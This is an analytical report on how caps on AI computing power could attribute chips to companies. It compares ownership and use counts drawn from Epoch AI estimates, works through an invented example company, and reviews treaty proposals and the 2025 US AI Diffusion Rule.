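# Attributing computing power to companies under a cap on total holdings

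## What a cap on computing power has to count

A holdings cap limits the total AI computing power that one actor, usually a company, may hold at one time. This computing power comes from AI chips, specialized processors that companies install in data centers to train AI models and run them for customers. A cap needs both a number and an attribution rule, which determines which actor each chip counts against. The rule matters because most leading developers rent from cloud companies, lease whole data centers or take capacity from an investor, and under each arrangement at least two parties can plausibly claim to "have" the same chip. The rule would hardly matter if every developer bought its own chips, housed them in its own buildings and let nobody else use them.

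Lawmakers have so far used thresholds on single training runs more than caps on total holdings. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Such a threshold measures the computation performed, whereas a holdings cap measures the capacity to perform it. Attribution is also easier under a threshold, because a training run has a developer no matter whose chips it ran on.

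The two instruments can produce very different measurements of the same company. Suppose a company holds 500,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each of which performs at most 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. On the fairly modest assumption that the fleet sustains a fifth of that peak, it performs 10^25 operations in about 14 hours. In a year it could complete more than 600 training runs that each stop just short of the European threshold.

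Advocates of a holdings cap want to close that gap because, they argue, many small runs, experiments and AI systems at work can add up to something dangerous even if no single run is large. The way developers use their computing power gives this argument some support. Epoch AI is a research organization that estimates how much AI hardware exists and who has it. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a developer with the equivalent of one million H100s could carry out dozens of training runs at once on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023. Epoch AI also estimates that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. In 2025 about half of OpenAI's total computing power went to inference, the running of finished models. A training-run threshold doesn't count any of that inference, including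 any used to run AI agents that do research. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a 2025 projection of chip supply and use, has a separate category for the computing power used to run such agents.

A cap on total holdings is blunt because it counts a chip the same whether it trains models or answers users' questions. The half of OpenAI's fleet used for inference served around a billion users, and all of it would count toward the cap.

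### Units

Chips differ widely in power, so a cap cannot simply count them. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, or H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. Amazon's Trainium2, at 1,299 trillion operations per second, counts as about two-thirds of an H100e. For chips that cannot calculate in 8 bits, Epoch AI uses the 16-bit figure instead.

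US export controls use another measure, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100's TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, so a cap of 500,000 H100e equals about 7.9 billion TPP. Multiplying by bit length makes scores comparable across number formats, since a chip that performs half as many operations on numbers twice as long gets the same score.

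Both units measure a chip's theoretical performance. Epoch AI cautions that a chip's real usefulness depends on the workload, and AI 2027's forecast switched from TPP to memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip moves stored data) to estimate how many research agents a fleet could run. Two companies with the same total under a cap could therefore run quite different numbers of agents. No attribution rule would fix this, because the flaw is in the unit of measurement.

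### Owning, operating, using and controlling

A party can be connected to a chip in four ways. The owner has legal title to it. The operator runs the data center, keeps the machines powered and connected, and can physically switch them off. The user is the party whose programs run on the chip. Someone may also control a company that owns, operates or uses the chip, through shares, votes, board seats or a contract.

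A single deal can change who uses a data center's chips without changing who owns them. Colossus 1, a data center near Memphis, holds more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, or about 280,000 H100e. The rocket company SpaceX owns the chips, and until the spring of 2026 its own AI laboratory, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), used them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) records that the rival developer Anthropic agreed in May to rent the entire site. A cap based on use would have moved about 280,000 H100e from SpaceX's total to Anthropic's, even though the chips stayed in place and SpaceX still owned them.

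Anthropic's newer projects also involve a separate operator. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes a program in which outside partners find the real estate and power and manage the data centers, while Anthropic leases computing power from them. Anthropic's prospectus also names Fluidstack, a data center firm, as a provider of development and operations services. Under a rule based only on legal ownership, little of this computing power would count toward Anthropic's total. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and that by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun.

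Because leases can be signed long before they start, a cap on what an actor holds "at one time" also has to specify when a holding begins. The options are signature, delivery of the chips and first operation, which can be years apart.

Control is the hardest of the four to pin down, because different people can hold the votes, the economic interest and the power to appoint the board. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes an unusually clear case. A company of the seven co-founders will hold one special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally but no economic rights. A trust with no financial stake has the power to elect most of the board. Another class of shares, held mainly by strategic business partners, has full economic rights and almost no votes. A control test based on votes would therefore identify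 the founders, one based on board appointments the trust, and one based on economic interest the investors. Three of those investors, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are also Anthropic's suppliers, competitors and customers.

### One stock of chips, two counts

Epoch AI publishes one count of the world's AI chips by owner and another by user. A cap would restrict different companies depending on which count a regulator followed.

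Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). OpenAI owns very little of the hardware it runs on but ranks first by use, with about 1.7 million H100e. Under a cap of 500,000 H100e, a rule based on ownership would put Google at about ten times the limit and leave OpenAI with ample room, while a rule based on use would put OpenAI at about three and a half times the limit.

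The table gives the count by use for December 2025. The ranges are wide enough that the order of the top two is uncertain.

| Developer | H100e used (median) | 90% range | Whose chips they mostly are |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Cloud companies |
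| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Its parent, Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Its parent, SpaceX |

Epoch AI bases its ownership figures on chip sales. Nvidia tells investors that around half of its data center revenue comes from a handful of very large customers. Epoch AI divides that half among them using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against the companies' reported capital spending. It assigns chips designed by Google and Amazon to those companies, and it counts chips that a developer rents from a cloud company as the cloud company's.

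Epoch AI treats joint ventures and financing vehicles more loosely. (A financing vehicle is a separate company that borrows money, owns chips or buildings and leases them to one user.) It sometimes attributes their chips to the technology company behind the project even though outside investors own part of them, as with some of xAI's data centers, and it describes its approach as "without strict legal/financial criteria". That is reasonable for a statistic meant to show which companies control the world's computing power, but a regulator who has to defend a penalty in court would need written criteria.

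The method for the count by use depends on what each developer has made public. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts that power into chips using Nvidia's sales mix and the power draw of each server type, which yields 1.74 million H100e. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million, so the estimate looks fairly reliable.

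The estimate for Anthropic rests on weaker evidence, a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic, a competitor, had about 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI's model multiplies 1,377 megawatts by 865 H100 equivalents (H100e) per megawatt to get 1.19 million H100e.

The model derives Google DeepMind's figure from Google's total. Google owned about 4.98 million H100e, of which some 69% were running, and DeepMind had perhaps 46% of those, which gives 1.58 million (4.98 million × 0.69 × 0.46). Epoch AI says the 46% share involves "significant guesswork", and it could plausibly be anything from a third to two-thirds. Meta's figure has the same weakness, because Meta does not disclose how it divides its chips between its AI laboratory and the systems that choose posts and advertisements. SpaceXAI's figure is the firmest because SpaceX has published chip counts for its sites, but even here the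 documentation gives a median of 635,000 and the announcement gave 615,000.

For the two laboratories with large parent companies, the word "actor" leaves unclear whether the cap applies to the laboratory or to its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain of ownership. If it applies to the ultimate parent, all of Google's chips count toward the cap, including those that rank search results. If it applies to the laboratory, somebody has to audit Google's internal allocation, which Google can change whenever it likes.

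"Use" needs a definition too. Epoch AI defines it as the capacity available to a developer, so rented chips count even when they sit idle. The definition is harder to apply when a cloud company runs a developer's model on its own chips and sells the output to its own customers. Microsoft does this with OpenAI's models, on a fleet that may be as much as a quarter of the size of OpenAI's own. Epoch AI leaves those chips out because OpenAI probably cannot redirect them to research and did not pay for them. It includes the equivalent capacity for Anthropic, roughly 10% of the company's total in 2025, because Anthropic does pay for it. Epoch AI's count therefore depends partly on who pays, and a cap would need an explicit rule for such chips.

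Chips in transit and storage account for another large discrepancy. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) calculates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025, but that only about 16 million were in operation if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two.

All of these numbers have since grown. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple what it spent the year before. Epoch AI infers from this that OpenAI's capacity will more than triple, which would take it past 5 million H100e. In April, before it added Colossus 1, Anthropic reported that it was using more than one million Trainium2 chips, equivalent to about 650,000 H100e. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10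 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $6.8 billion for cloud computing in all of 2025.

SpaceX owned about 1.4 million H100e by the middle of 2026, and renting out Colossus 1 left about 1.1 million for its own laboratory. Google was due to rent about 280,000 more from October. *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) reports a fleet approaching 1.44 million physical chips, but one recent Nvidia chip can have the computing power of about 2.5 H100s. Epoch AI's documentation gives no estimate later than December 2025 for DeepMind or Meta's laboratory.

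### The example company

To compare attribution rules on equal terms it helps to hold the facts still. The company that follows is an invention. It develops AI models, it is subject to a cap of 500,000 H100e (a round number; published proposals set their own levels), and it has some connection to 900,000 H100e:

- (a) It owns 100,000 outright and uses them.
- (b) A subsidiary owns 50,000. The company has 60% of the subsidiary and uses all of these chips.
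- (c) A joint venture owns 100,000. The company has 40% of the venture, but only the other partner uses the chips.
- (d) It leases a whole data center with 200,000. The chips belong to a financing vehicle in which it has no shares.
- (e) It rents 400,000 from two cloud companies, 200,000 from each.
- (f) It uses 50,000 in a cluster that belongs to one of its investors. The investor has 15% of the company and takes its payment in shares.

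Five simple attribution rules give five totals, in thousands of H100e:

| Holding | Own title | Title, with majority-owned companies | In proportion to shares | Use | Any tie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (a) owned outright | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| (b) 60% subsidiary | 0 | 50 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| (c) 40% joint venture | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 100 |
| (d) leased data center | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
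| (e) two clouds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| (f) investor's cluster | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 100 | 150 | 170 | 800 | 900 |

The company holds title to chips equal to a fifth of the cap, but the chips it uses exceed the cap by 60%. It does not come close to a breach under any of the three rules based on ownership. Carefully counting shareholdings as well as title adds only 70,000 H100e, and 40,000 of that is in chips the company cannot run programs on. None of the three rules counts the leased and rented chips in (d) and (e), which make up three-quarters of what the company uses.

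An attribution rule undercounts when an actor benefits from chips that do not count against it. Counting by title misses 700,000 of the 800,000 H100e that the example company uses. Those chips count against other owners, but there may still be no breach. If the financing vehicle and the two clouds own nothing else, each holds 200,000 H100e, well under the cap. The company could lease from ten such vehicles and assemble two million H100e in the same way.

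The opposite error is to attribute one chip to two actors. A rule that counted both title and use would attribute the 650,000 H100e in (d), (e) and (f) both to the example company and to the vehicle, the clouds and the investor. In a statistic this is a mistake, and compilers take care to avoid it. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), which counts Nvidia chips by owner or operator, leaves tenants out for this reason. Double counting would also be a mistake in a cap that divided a fixed world total into quotas, because the quotas would add up to more chips than exist.

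A cap that limits each actor separately does not need holdings to add up to a total, so its drafters may want to count the same chips against both the owner and the user. SpaceX does not use Colossus 1 while Anthropic rents it, but SpaceX keeps the chips when the rental ends. Counting them against the owner as well as the user stops a company from building up a stock far above the cap and renting it out until it wants the chips back. However, an ordinary cloud company with 600,000 H100e, rented out in small lots to thousands of customers, would exceed the cap without training or running any model of its own. Drafters who count chips against both sides therefore have to exempt such a company, give it a higher limit, or accept that it must shrink.

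## Proposed international limits on computing capacity

The published proposals for an international limit on AI computing power apply the limit to an AI system, a cluster of linked chips or a data center. They mostly avoid the question of whether to attribute the hardware to the company that owns it or the company that uses it. They are therefore poor models for a cap on a company's total holdings, but they show how much a regulator could do without an attribution rule.

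*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the enforcement measures in eight proposals. Four of them set numerical limits, all meant to keep developers from building dangerously powerful AI before anyone knows how to control it. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) would have governments restrict computing power largely through controls built into the chips. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2024) proposes national licensing and a treaty to prevent superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) for 20 years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes controls on chips and their buyers that governments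 could use to halt large training runs.

All four proposals limit the total number of operations in a training run, at levels from 10^24 (Scher and colleagues) to 10^27 (Aguirre; Miotti and colleagues). The phrase "compute cap" often means a limit of this kind. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, an earlier draft by Miotti and a co-author, uses it for a ban on developing AI systems above a threshold. Three of the proposals also set a threshold for speed, in operations per second, which is closer to a limit on holdings because speed is a property of hardware.

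### The limits in H100-equivalents

A limit in operations per second allows a different number of chips depending on the length of the numbers they process. An H100 performs at most 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Aguirre's upper limit of 10^20 operations per second therefore corresponds to about 101,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic or about 50,500 in 8-bit arithmetic.

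| Proposal | Limit | H100s at 16 bits | H100s at 8 bits | What happens above it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aguirre | 10^20 per second | 101,000 | 50,500 | Prohibition |
| Aguirre | 10^18 per second | 1,010 | 505 | Reporting; permission from a remote "governor" |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^19 per second | 10,100 | 5,050 | Prohibition |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^17 per second | 101 | 51 | License |
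| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100e | 16 | 16 | Declared site and monitoring |

Aguirre leaves the counting standard to bodies such as NIST, the US standards agency. A footnote in the essay equates 10^18 operations per second with about 1,000 H100s, based on their 16-bit speed, or about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. Measured the same way, a B200 is only about two and a half times as fast as an H100, so the two figures must use different bases. A regulator who counted chips this way would allow a company four times as much computing power in H100s as in B200s.

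Scher and colleagues avoid the problem by defining an H100-equivalent (H100e) through total processing performance (TPP), which is the same either way. Their threshold of 16 H100e equals a TPP of 253,184. They also cover any cluster whose chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, regardless of its computing speed.

All of these limits are much smaller than the computing capacity of the leading developers. OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, which is 17 times Aguirre's upper limit in 16-bit arithmetic and 34 times in 8-bit arithmetic. It is about 170 and 340 times the 10^19 limit, respectively. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers in Epoch AI's count, used at least six times what Aguirre's limit would allow if it applied to a developer's total. The example company's cap of 500,000 H100e is roughly 10^21 8-bit operations per second, ten times the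 highest limit in the table.

### Systems, data centers and buyers

Aguirre's limit, however, applies to the speed at which one AI system runs, not to a developer's total computing power. The essay's *Appendixes* define this speed as the computation that goes into the system's next output, divided by the time since its last one. For a single model that produces output at a steady pace, this is roughly the speed of the cluster it runs on. A developer could own a million H100s and comply, as long as no single system used more than 50,000 or 100,000 of them at once.

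Aguirre uses a "compute causal graph" to work out what went into an output. The graph covers every computation that could have changed the result, including the training of any other model whose output served as data, and stops where a person significantly changed the input. This method attributes computing power to an output instead of a company, so rented chips, a partner's chips and the developer's own all count if they contributed.

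The boundary of a system is hard to define. If thousands of AI research agents read and build on one another's results, a strict reading of the graph would treat them as one system, and the limit would restrict a large part of a developer's fleet. A looser reading would treat each agent as a separate system, and the limit would have little effect.

The requirements that start at 10^18 operations per second apply to hardware. Chips in a fast-linked cluster of that size would need regular permission from a remote governor, by default the company that sold them, to keep computing. The "custodian" would also report the total computation performed on its hardware. Aguirre does not define the custodian, and in a leased data center it could be the owner, the firm that runs the building or the tenant. The provisions do not mention subsidiaries or joint ventures.

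In the plan by Miotti and colleagues, exceeding the lower limit triggers a license requirement. ControlAI, the campaign group behind the plan, published a brief on this license. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* requires it for cloud providers and data centers that operate above 10^17 operations per second. A data center is a single site, while a cloud provider is a company that may have many sites, and the brief does not specify whether a provider must add together the capacity of its sites.

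Whether the limit applies to a site or a provider makes no practical difference at 10^17, because any serious cloud business would need the license either way. The distinction matters a great deal at the prohibition level of 10^19. A per-site limit would let a provider run any number of sites with 5,000 H100s each, whereas a per-provider limit would have put Google about a thousand times over it at the end of 2025. The brief addresses renting by requiring license holders to run know-your-customer checks, but it has no provision for totaling what one customer rents from several providers.

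Al Ramiah and colleagues set no hardware limit of their own, but their proposal comes closest to attributing chips to particular actors. Under their export controls, an international body would classify buyers and decide how many chips each may receive, much as a 2025 US rule set allocations for companies. A registry would also record each chip's owners, transfers and declared use from the factory onward. But a buyer's quota counts purchases, so it would miss nearly all the computing power the example company uses. The company bought 100,000 H100e itself, and its subsidiary bought 50,000. The proposal has no rule for affiliates, so it is unclear whether the subsidiary's chips would count against the same quota.

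Koopmanschap and Barten sort the measures in all eight proposals into 34 categories, from satellite surveillance to kill switches. None of the categories is a rule for deciding which company a chip counts against. This may be partly because Koopmanschap and Barten chose to consider only technical feasibility, not legal or commercial obstacles, but the proposals themselves contain no such rule either.

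### Registering every cluster, whoever owns it

Scher and colleagues propose the most developed alternative to attribution. Their treaty would cover any set of AI chips with more than 16 H100e of capacity if the chips are in the same place, are connected by fast enough links, or work together on a job. Three servers of eight H100s each in one building would be enough. Ownership does not matter, so two tenants with 12 H100s each in the same building would together have a covered cluster, though neither would alone.

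The duties fall on governments, not companies. Within 120 days, each member state must find every covered cluster on its territory, put it in a facility open to inspection and submit a register. It must update the register at least every 90 days. The register lists the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips and how they connect, but does not have to list the owner or the user. Clusters stay privately owned, and the owner of a small cluster that has to move into a larger facility can go on using it remotely.

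Such a rule avoids several attribution problems. A developer gains nothing by placing chips in a shell company, because the rule does not add up holdings by company. For the same reason, no one has to divide a joint venture's chips between its partners. Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1 from SpaceX would not have changed the register.

A cap on holdings also relies on tools that are closer to ready. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rated tracking chip shipments and inspecting data centers as ready to use. They found that controls built into chips, which Aguirre's plan relies on, had no working prototypes.

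Finding the clusters is the hard part. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but had located facilities housing only 15% of them. An inspectorate starting from public data would therefore know far more about who owns the chips than about where they are. However, Epoch AI was looking only for large facilities, and governments can demand records that researchers cannot.

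Satellite images reliably reveal data centers down to about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100e, mainly because of their cooling equipment. Below that size, a data center looks much like a hospital or a supermarket from above, and at 100 H100e it fits in a shipping container. The 10^19 limit is equivalent to between 5,000 and 10,000 H100s, so satellites could miss a cluster just large enough to exceed it. The 16 H100e threshold is hundreds of times lower, and detecting violations of it would depend on sales records, informants and searches.

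A limit on cluster size does not limit total holdings, because an actor may have as many permitted clusters as it can pay for. Suppose a regulator turned Aguirre's 10^20 into a limit on the size of one cluster, counted in 8-bit operations. The example company's leased data center, with 200,000 H100e, would break the limit if its chips formed a single cluster. The financing vehicle that owns the chips could comply by dividing them into four separate clusters of 50,000. The company could spread all 800,000 H100e that it uses over 16 clusters of that size. Under a limit of 10^19, it would need 160 clusters of 5,000, which would be expensive and inconvenient but would not reduce its total.

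Splitting a fleet makes it harder to train one large model, because the chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly, but this obstacle is shrinking. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite work at Google DeepMind in which training across separated groups of chips needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth and produced comparable models. A cluster limit therefore needs a rule on when sites joined by a network count as one cluster. Many activities that worry advocates of a holdings cap, such as small experiments and agents doing research, also need little communication between clusters.

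To prevent this, Scher and colleagues rely on restricting what chips do. Their treaty allows a declared cluster to be any size. The example company could keep all 900,000 H100e to which it has any tie, with inspectors at each site. But it could not complete a training run above 10^24 operations, a threshold its 800,000 H100e would reach in less than an hour at a fifth of their peak speed. Because a company with this much capacity could break the rule so quickly, the treaty depends heavily on inspectors, and so it requires operators to switch chips off wherever inspectors cannot establish what the chips are doing.

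The draft treaty's one limit on totals applies to the whole world. Its governing council could restrict annual production of AI chips to stop countries from building up a surplus, but the market would still determine how much of the supply went to any one company.

### Limits on companies

A few authors do propose regulating at the level of the company. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a case for regulating frontier developers as entities instead of regulating their individual models, with a company's yearly spending on AI research or computing power as a possible trigger. Because rent counts as spending, the trigger would cover leased and rented chips, which a count based on legal title misses. But it would bring a company under supervision without limiting how much computing power it may hold, and a regulator would still have to decide whose spending to add together.

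*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) is unusual in examining caps on actors directly. It distinguishes two kinds. A hardware cap restricts the speed of the chips that an actor may "own and use". An operations cap restricts how many calculations the actor may perform in a period, for example 10^21 a month. A single H100 could complete that many in about 12 days at half its peak 8-bit speed.

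Barnett examined whether either cap would slow the discovery of better training methods. This matters for any limit on computing power, because better methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer chips. He listed 36 innovations used in two openly documented models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3. For each one, he estimated the total operations in the experiments from the paper that introduced it and the combined speed of the hardware that ran them.

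About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible under a hardware cap of eight H100s, and about half under a cap equal to the number of operations used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. The researchers who introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used one machine with less than a tenth of the 16-bit speed of an H100.

The two caps would have stopped different work. Nine of the innovations needed almost no operations because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and required only short tests, but some of those tests needed many chips at once. ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's training across chips, needed hardware as fast as about 50 H100s but a negligible number of operations. The hardware cap of eight H100s would therefore have blocked it, while any operations cap would have allowed it.

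These results probably understate how much computing research uses. Barnett counted only published experiments, which leaves out failures and later tests at larger scale, and he had no access to the internal work of companies such as OpenAI. Given how much of OpenAI's computing goes to experiments, the omissions could be large. Researchers under a cap, however, would use computing more sparingly. Among innovations that needed a measurable number of operations, the number needed grew by a factor of about two and a half each year, and the amount of hardware needed roughly doubled each year. If that growth continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. That is still only a five-hundredth of the example company's cap of 500,000 H100e, so the cap would do little by itself to slow this kind of discovery.

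The difference between the two caps also affects attribution. Under Barnett's hardware cap, the example company's total depends on how "own and use" is read. It is 100,000 H100e if a chip counts only when the company both owns and uses it, and 800,000 H100e if either is enough.

A cap on operations makes that choice unnecessary, because it counts operations against whoever runs them, regardless of who owns the chips. If two customers share a chip over a month, each customer's operations count against its own allowance, and nobody counts the chip twice. In the example company's joint venture, the operations count against the partner that runs programs there.

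Suppose the company had a monthly allowance of 5 × 10^26 operations, about what 500,000 H100e perform in 30 days at a fifth of their 8-bit peak. At that pace, its 800,000 H100e would use up the allowance on the 19th day. The company could stop then until the next month, or it could run everything more slowly from the start. Either way it would keep all its chips, whereas a hardware cap of 500,000 H100e would make it give up 300,000. If it decided to ignore the allowance, it could use all its chips the same day.

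Metering operations also does not settle who counts as one user. A developer that divided its work among three subsidiaries would have three monthly allowances unless the rule treated the subsidiaries as one user.

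## The 2025 AI Diffusion Rule and counting by corporate family

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a US export-control rule better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, set numerical limits on stocks of AI chips and included wording for adding up the chips of related companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports of sensitive technology, issued the rule in January 2025.

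The rule is the closest thing in law so far to a cap on total holdings, but it limited where companies could put their chips more than how many they could have. A US company that kept all its chips in the United States could own any number. The government never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, so its wording can only be tested against hypothetical cases.

### Country allocations

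The rule required a license to export advanced AI chips to any country, but relaxed that requirement for some destinations. It covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, about 30% of an H100's, and some weaker chips with a lot of computing power for their size.

The rule divided countries into three groups. The first was the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based there could generally buy chips without a license if they certified that they would meet certain conditions. The second was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, for which the agency would refuse licenses by default. Every other country, including Poland, India, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, had a numerical allocation.

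A company's group depended on where its ultimate parent was headquartered as well as on its own address. The agency would treat a data center firm in Malaysia as Chinese if its ultimate parent was headquartered in China. The agency justified the worldwide license requirement partly by pointing to reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls.

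The default allocation was 790 million TPP per country for the whole period from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The agency would normally approve licenses up to that level and refuse them beyond it. It could double the allocation for a country whose government promised to protect the chips.

The rule describes the allocation as an installed base, meaning chips in place, but the Bureau of Industry and Security planned to measure it by adding up the licenses it issued from 2025 on. A chip would count from the day it was licensed, possibly long before anyone switched it on. Chips exported before 2025 would not count, which favored countries that had bought early.

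Under a separate limit for small orders, a buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a license. For this purpose the rule defined the buyer as the ultimate parent, so a group of companies could not multiply its allowance by ordering through several subsidiaries. A buyer based in an allied country could count the chips against the allowance of the company that would operate them. This was one of the few cases in the rule where a chip counted against someone other than its owner.

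### Allocations for approved companies

Data center companies that needed more chips could apply for national or universal approval. Once a company was approved, its chips no longer counted against the host country's allocation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* gives the example of an imaginary "company ABC", whose chips count against the host country's allocation until the company is approved and gets its own.

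National approval covered one country at a time, and the company's allocation there rose every quarter until 2027. The agency set the allocation to stay about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need.

| Limit | TPP | H100e | Counted against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small orders, per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | Ultimate parent |
| Default country allocation, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | Destination country |
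| Nationally approved company, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 | Company, in one country |
| Same, late 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 | Company, in one country |
| Same, late 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 | Company, in one country |
| Same, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 | Company, in one country |

This company allocation looks most like a holdings cap, because it limited how much computing power one company could have in place at one time. But the rule applied the limit to each country separately, so a company with approval in ten countries could have had 3.2 million H100e in 2027, nearly twice what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. The rule also set no ceiling on a country's total, since any number of approved companies could operate there.

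The allocation was "per-company", and the provision that sets it does not specify whether a company includes its affiliates. If the agency had approved two subsidiaries of the same parent, each might have been allowed 320,000 H100e in the same country. The agency could have refused the second application, but at its discretion rather than under a counting rule.

### The total for universally approved companies

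Universal approval was open to companies based in the United States or one of the 18 allies, and it let them build data centers anywhere outside the embargoed group. In place of fixed allocations they had three percentage limits, in paragraph 6 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*:

- A company could place no more than 25% of its total AI computing power outside the United States and the 18 allies.
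- It could place no more than 7% in any single country outside that group.
- A US company could place no more than 50% outside the United States.

Under the rule, a US provider with 1,000,000 H100e had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could place up to 250,000 in the middle group of countries, but no more than 70,000 in any one of them, so it would need at least four of those countries to place the full 250,000.

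The drafters had to write an attribution rule to calculate the total on which the percentage was based. It counted the TPP of all advanced chips "owned by the entity and all its subsidiary and parent entities". This extends a title test up and down the corporate family. A subsidiary's chips count in full even if outsiders hold 40% of its shares, and the chips of a company that is neither a subsidiary nor a parent do not count at all. Paragraph 6 does not define "subsidiary" or "parent" or set an ownership percentage, unlike US sanctions law, which uses a 50% ownership test.

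The rule counted a rented chip toward its owner's total, and it likewise required the owner to apply for approval. If a different company operated the chips, that company needed approval too, but paragraph 6 still counted only chips that the corporate family owned. OpenAI owns very little of its hardware, so it would have had a very small total and hardly any allowance for its own chips abroad. It could have rented far more in the same countries from cloud companies that were within their limits.

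The rule dealt with users mainly by restricting what they did. An approved company needed permission to rent chips to a customer based outside the allied group for training a model above 10^26 operations. Customers could rent chips to run finished models. Nationally approved companies also had to give the agency a list of their customers. These provisions did not change which company's total a chip counted toward.

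Paragraph 6 appears to leave sister companies out of each other's totals, because two subsidiaries of one parent are neither parent nor subsidiary to each other. Suppose a universally approved company has 1,000,000 H100e, of which 70,000 are in one middle-group country, exactly at its 7% limit. In 2027, a sister company with national approval fills its own allocation of 320,000 in the same country. The first company is still at 7%, but the two together have 390,000 of their 1,320,000 H100e there, or almost 30%.

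The Bureau of Industry and Security might have argued that a parent "owns" whatever its subsidiaries own, which would include sister companies in the count. But company law normally treats a subsidiary's property as belonging to the subsidiary, and the rule could have named sister companies explicitly, as it did in an exception for chip manufacturers. That exception defines a firm as including its subsidiaries, its parents "and other subsidiaries of the same parent". Counting by ultimate parent, as the rule did for small orders, would also have included sister companies.

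**Acquisitions.** Because the limits are percentages, a company can raise them by buying another company that owns many chips. Suppose the provider with 1,000,000 H100e buys a company that has 200,000, all in the United States:

| Limit | Before the purchase | After | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside the allied group (25%) | 250,000 | 300,000 | 50,000 |
| Any one country outside it (7%) | 70,000 | 84,000 | 14,000 |
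| Outside the United States (50%) | 500,000 | 600,000 | 100,000 |

The provider may now place 50,000 more H100e in the middle group, even though nobody has made or moved a chip. If it was already at its limit there and shipped newly bought chips instead of moving old ones, it could send about 67,000, because each new chip also adds to the total.

If the acquired chips are all in one middle-group country, the combined company would have at least 16.7% of its total there, against a limit of 7%. But paragraph 6 forbids a company to "transfer or install" more than its allowed share, and a company that buys stock in the chips' owner arguably does neither.

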